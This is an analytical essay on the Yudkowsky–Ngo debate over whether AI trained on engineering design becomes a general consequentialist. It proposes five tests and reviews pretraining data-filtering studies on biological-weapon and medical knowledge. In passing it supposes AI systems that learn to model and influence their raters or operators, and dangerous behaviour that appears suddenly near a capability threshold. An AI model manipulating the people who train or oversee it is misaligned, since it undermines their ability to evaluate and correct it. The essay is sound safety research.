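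Yudkowsky and Ngo continued the argument in public comments, which Shah and Yudkowsky quote at the start of their exchange. Yudkowsky said that Ngo was treating probability theory as if it were Newtonian gravity. Astronomers could use Newton's theory to work out where to look for Neptune because it describes how planets move, but probability theory is a way of reasoning and isn't expected to yield discoveries like that. Yudkowsky thought we should ask how we know that a particular thing in the world is close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. He compared hearing that something was a prediction of consequentialism to hearing the financier George Soros call it a prediction of "reflexivity", his theory of how beliefs and markets affect each other. Ngo said advance predictions would help him tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

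Yudkowsky is right that a process which picks *x* because S(R(x)) is high is selecting by consequences. This is true by definition, so it needs no experiment. But he also forecasts that training will produce systems close to this abstraction, with a search general enough to cover people, before it produces narrow designers. This forecast is an empirical claim, so Ngo's demand is reasonable here.

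The usual rule for weighing evidence explains what is wrong with facts that everybody accepts. If Y is Yudkowsky's view, N is Ngo's and E is an observation, then

odds of Y over N after E = odds before E × P(E | Y) / P(E | N)

Both views predict that people want some things more than others, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and observing this doesn't change the odds between them. A prediction made in advance fixes P(E | Y), the probability of E if theory Y is true, before anyone knows whether E will happen. Otherwise a supporter can decide afterwards that the theory implied E all along. Yudkowsky objected that a theory fits everything only when somebody derives its predictions incorrectly. Ngo said that whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions correctly was the point in dispute.

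Yudkowsky's own record gives some reason for caution. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and so gets better at redesigning itself. Much of the later progress in AI came instead from using far more computing power. He told Ngo that his argument still held for sufficiently capable AIs, but that he had missed a more boring way for AI to advance quickly. Ngo concluded that the argument about consequentialism likewise has an unstated premise, that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that people should state such premises explicitly.

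Wentworth later supplied a prediction of the sort Ngo wanted, about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B by spending energy, and turn B back into A. If its chemistry is coherent, one should be able to assign a value *v* to each substance so that the cell suppresses any reaction that lowers total value. Running both reactions at once would then require

v(A) + v(energy) ≤ v(B) and v(B) ≤ v(A)

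which is impossible if energy has a positive value. This is the loop of oranges and apples again. Wentworth allowed that a cell might burn energy this way to hold a concentration steady or respond quickly. If biologists found such a loop and could discover no benefit from it, he would count that heavily against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful. However, it tests whether selection makes a system coherent, which is some distance from whether training on molecules makes a system able to deal with people. The five tests below come closer to that question.

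### A machine built by specialists

Drexler's view would gain most if a chain of specialised systems produced a new kind of physical machine. Most designed proteins so far only bind to another molecule, so they would not qualify. A fair test might be a molecular machine that takes parts from a solution, joins them in a chosen order and repeats the cycle, and that isn't copied from anything in a living cell. Drexler would expect specialised systems to achieve this with people making the larger decisions. Yudkowsky would expect the project to fail, or to succeed only because a person or a general AI supplied the new concepts.

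The researchers would therefore have to measure what people contributed. They could record each human decision and later repeat that part of the project with a simple rule in the person's place. This is better than counting hours or words, because a single remark that light is the wrong trigger may matter more than a month of routine choices. Suppose people made 400 decisions, and replacing 390 of them changed almost nothing, but replacing the other ten cut the chance of success from 60 per cent to 5. Those ten decisions would then account for most of what the specialised systems could not do.

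That result would support Yudkowsky's claim that the invention needs some deep steps. It would also be good news for safety, because people would have taken those steps instead of an AI. The outcome would be ambiguous if a general language model made the ten decisions, since Drexler could say the model was filling one more role and Ngo could say it was the overseer he had warned about. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the chemistry might be too difficult or the money might run out.

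### Equal engineers and their knowledge of people

Yudkowsky's forecast implies that an AI good at open-ended design will also be good at predicting and influencing people, or will need only a little training to become so. On Ngo's view, systems that design equally well could differ greatly in this respect. To test this, researchers would select systems that score the same on design problems requiring new concepts, then measure how well each one predicts people's choices and how far it can change the choices of volunteers.

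An equally important test would be to train each system briefly on human behaviour and count the examples it needs to reach a set standard. A system that needs a thousand examples, rather than a billion, is a small change away from the ability.

The main difficulty is that nearly all capable systems have read an enormous amount of text by and about people. If G is the amount of such text, D is design skill and H is skill with humans, the correlation that remains when G is held fixed is

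(r_DH − r_DG · r_HG) / √[(1 − r_DG²)(1 − r_HG²)]

where each *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of the three. If r_DH is 0.8, r_DG is 0.9 and r_HG is 0.85, the result is only about 0.15. Designers would then be good with people mostly because they had read the same things, and someone could in principle build a designer that had not. A high remaining correlation would favour Yudkowsky.

A system that starts out very bad at dealing with people but learns very fast would not settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky could say that its general abilities carried over to people with little training, just as someone who had only driven red cars might need one lesson to drive a blue one. Ngo could reply that its operators don't have to give it that training.

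### The reward for modelling people

In the second September session, Ngo proposed a measure of his own. He asked how much extra reward an AI that designs nanosystems gets "from starting to model humans, versus from becoming better at nanoengineering". Let J be the average reward, *h* the capacity the network devotes to modelling humans and *e* the capacity it devotes to engineering. The comparison is then between two slopes:

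∂J/∂h and ∂J/∂e

Gradient descent gives more of a system's capacity to whatever raises its reward faster. If the reward comes from a chemistry simulator, nothing the system learns about people can change its score. If engineers rate the designs, learning what impresses them raises the score.

The slopes also change during training. Early on, an extra unit of capacity might add 5 points to the score if used for engineering and 0.5 if used to model the raters. Once the system has learned most of the engineering that its examples can teach, the first figure might fall to 0.2, and the extra unit would raise the score more if used to model the raters. Researchers should therefore measure the slopes late in training, on the hardest designs. A large ∂J/∂h would undermine Ngo's hope that technical training puts little pressure on a system to understand people.

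Yudkowsky doubted that a small ∂J/∂h would show much, since humans can build reactors even though evolution never rewarded them for it. Ngo replied that abilities carry over like this only when each generation has to learn new goals, as the genetic bottleneck forces humans to do. A test would be to train a network from scratch on a simulator's scores, so that ∂J/∂h is zero throughout, and then count the examples it needs to learn about people. If it needs far fewer than an untrained network, Yudkowsky is right that the ability can come as a by-product. If it needs about as many, Ngo is right to rely on ∂J/∂h.

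The measure is harder to apply to a language model, which already contains a lot of information about people before its engineering training starts. More capacity for modelling humans might not increase its reward, even if it got a good deal of reward by using the information it already had. Researchers would then have to block the use of that information during training and measure how far the reward fell.

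### Taking subjects out of the training data

Of the five tests, researchers have gone furthest with removing a subject from the training data, although they did it to prevent misuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent from a shorter final stage.

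The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer would get 46 per cent of these right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, they scored each possible answer separately so that a model could not compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. Further training usually undoes safeguards added to a finished model within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material.

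However, the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues added a second safeguard that blocked this, but nothing they tried withstood further training combined with such a passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may acquire it through tools such as online search. A filtered model therefore lacks knowledge of the subject but can still reason about it, as Yudkowsky would expect of a general reasoner with a gap in its knowledge.

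*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. It compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering had a much smaller effect, equivalent to reducing computing power about thirtyfold. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, but no worse in other sciences or the humanities.

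The effect grew with model size, which counts somewhat against the idea that a larger model will fill in the missing subject by itself. Filtered models could still identify medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones, and token filtering made them easier to train to refuse medical questions. They could therefore detect gaps in their knowledge, which a capable agent might use to decide what to look up.

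Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). The model's margin above chance on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 per cent, and the model kept its useful abilities. If guessing would score 25 per cent and an unfiltered model 40, the filtered model would score 35. AI companies may have run larger experiments that nobody outside them has seen. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that these companies reveal very little about how they filter their data.

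These experiments showed that a model can lose one specialised subject while neighbouring ones stay almost intact, which slightly favours Ngo and Drexler. But the experiments tested factual knowledge, and none of the models was close to being able to invent a machine. Information about people is also much harder to remove from training data than medicine. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases in English documents, and text that reveals something about people is far more common than those phrases. A filter would have to remove most conversation, history and fiction, as well as any explanation of why somebody wanted a bearing.

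An experiment would need at least two models, one trained without text about people and one trained with the same amount of text removed at random. Both would receive design problems in formal notation, so that the first would not fail merely because it misunderstood the request. Ngo's view suggests that the two would design about equally well, and that the first would stay ignorant of people unless somebody taught it. Yudkowsky would expect a sufficiently strong designer to work out that somebody had built its instruments and chosen its problems. If the first model designed worse, it would be hard to tell whether invention requires knowledge of people or whether most methods of invention are simply recorded in people's writing.

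### One agent or many parts

The remaining test compares a unified agent with a divided system that uses the same total computing power, on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. Drexler and Christiano would expect the divided system to keep up, perhaps with a constant loss of performance. Yudkowsky would expect it to fall further behind as the tasks become less familiar. Ngo is closer to Yudkowsky on this question, since he told Drexler that unified agents would eventually win.

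The million-step puzzle was at the familiar end of the range, since the prompt included the rule for solving it. At the other end would be tasks that nobody yet knows how to divide, such as explaining why a new material fails when every standard theory predicts that it should hold. The computing budget should cover finding the division, because that is supposed to be the hard part.

Researchers would have to settle in advance how to compare the scores, because otherwise either side could pick the scale that suited it after seeing the results. Suppose the unified agent solves 80 per cent of familiar tasks and the divided system solves 75 per cent, while on strange tasks the figures are 8 and 3 per cent. The gap is five percentage points in both cases, but the unified agent's odds of success are 1.3 times the divided system's on familiar tasks and 2.8 times on strange ones.

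Researchers would also have to report how much of the divided system's reasoning happened in its largest unsupervised component. If one component did 90 per cent of the work on the strangest tasks, the system would be effectively unified, and its success would not support Christiano's position. A growing gap between unified and divided systems might also exist because companies have put far more effort into improving unified agents. The gap would be stronger evidence if it persisted after several years of serious work on divided ones.

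### Success by a general model

A general model may well design the first nanosystem. This would do little to settle whether Yudkowsky's argument is right, because developers would probably use a general model whether or not the work required one. People would probably still take its success as confirmation of the argument.

Suppose the first system to succeed at strong engineering design has a 95 per cent chance of being general if generality is required in practice, and an 80 per cent chance if generality is merely convenient. A general system succeeding first would then multiply the odds that generality is required by only about 1.2, while a narrow system succeeding first would divide them by 4. A well-funded attempt with narrow systems would therefore be the more informative experiment, but it is also the one companies have the least commercial reason to run.

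### Testing near the dangerous level

All five tests would use systems weaker than those the argument concerns. If AI deepens gradually, as Shah expects, trouble should appear in mild forms first, but a sharper change might give no such warning. Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but that he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo later called the appeal to this difference between human minds one of the weakest parts of Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky also expected less than five years between roughly human AGI and AI that could destroy the world, which would leave little time for experiments.

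A simple model illustrates the difficulty. Let *c* be a system's ability on a scale from 0 to 100, and let the chance of seriously dangerous behaviour in a test be

1 / (1 + e^(−(c − 70)/w))

where *w* determines how gradually the danger appears. At an ability of 50, the chance is about 12 per cent if *w* is 10, but only one in 22,000 if *w* is 2. A hundred tests without trouble would practically rule out the gradual version. They would hardly affect the sharp version, which predicts a clean record 99.5 per cent of the time, and a view on which such systems are never dangerous predicts it every time. Good behaviour below the threshold therefore cannot tell Yudkowsky's worst case from complete safety. It can only show that the danger, if it exists, does not arrive gradually.

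Yudkowsky's view makes predictions that researchers can test well before systems reach a dangerous level of capability. If difficult technical work produces general habits of search, then systems trained only on such work should become steadily quicker to learn about people, even while their behaviour remains harmless. Yudkowsky has some responsibility to offer such predictions, since other people have little reason to believe a theory that rules out no observations until the last moment.

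Researchers could build a small artificial world with its own chemistry and a simulated operator who sets the problems, then train an agent there only to design machines. The agent might discover the operator and start to influence the operator, but it could do no harm outside the simulation as long as the simulation had no way out. If the agent didn't discover the operator, the result would be less informative, because the artificial world might be too simple to need the kind of thinking that Yudkowsky has in mind.
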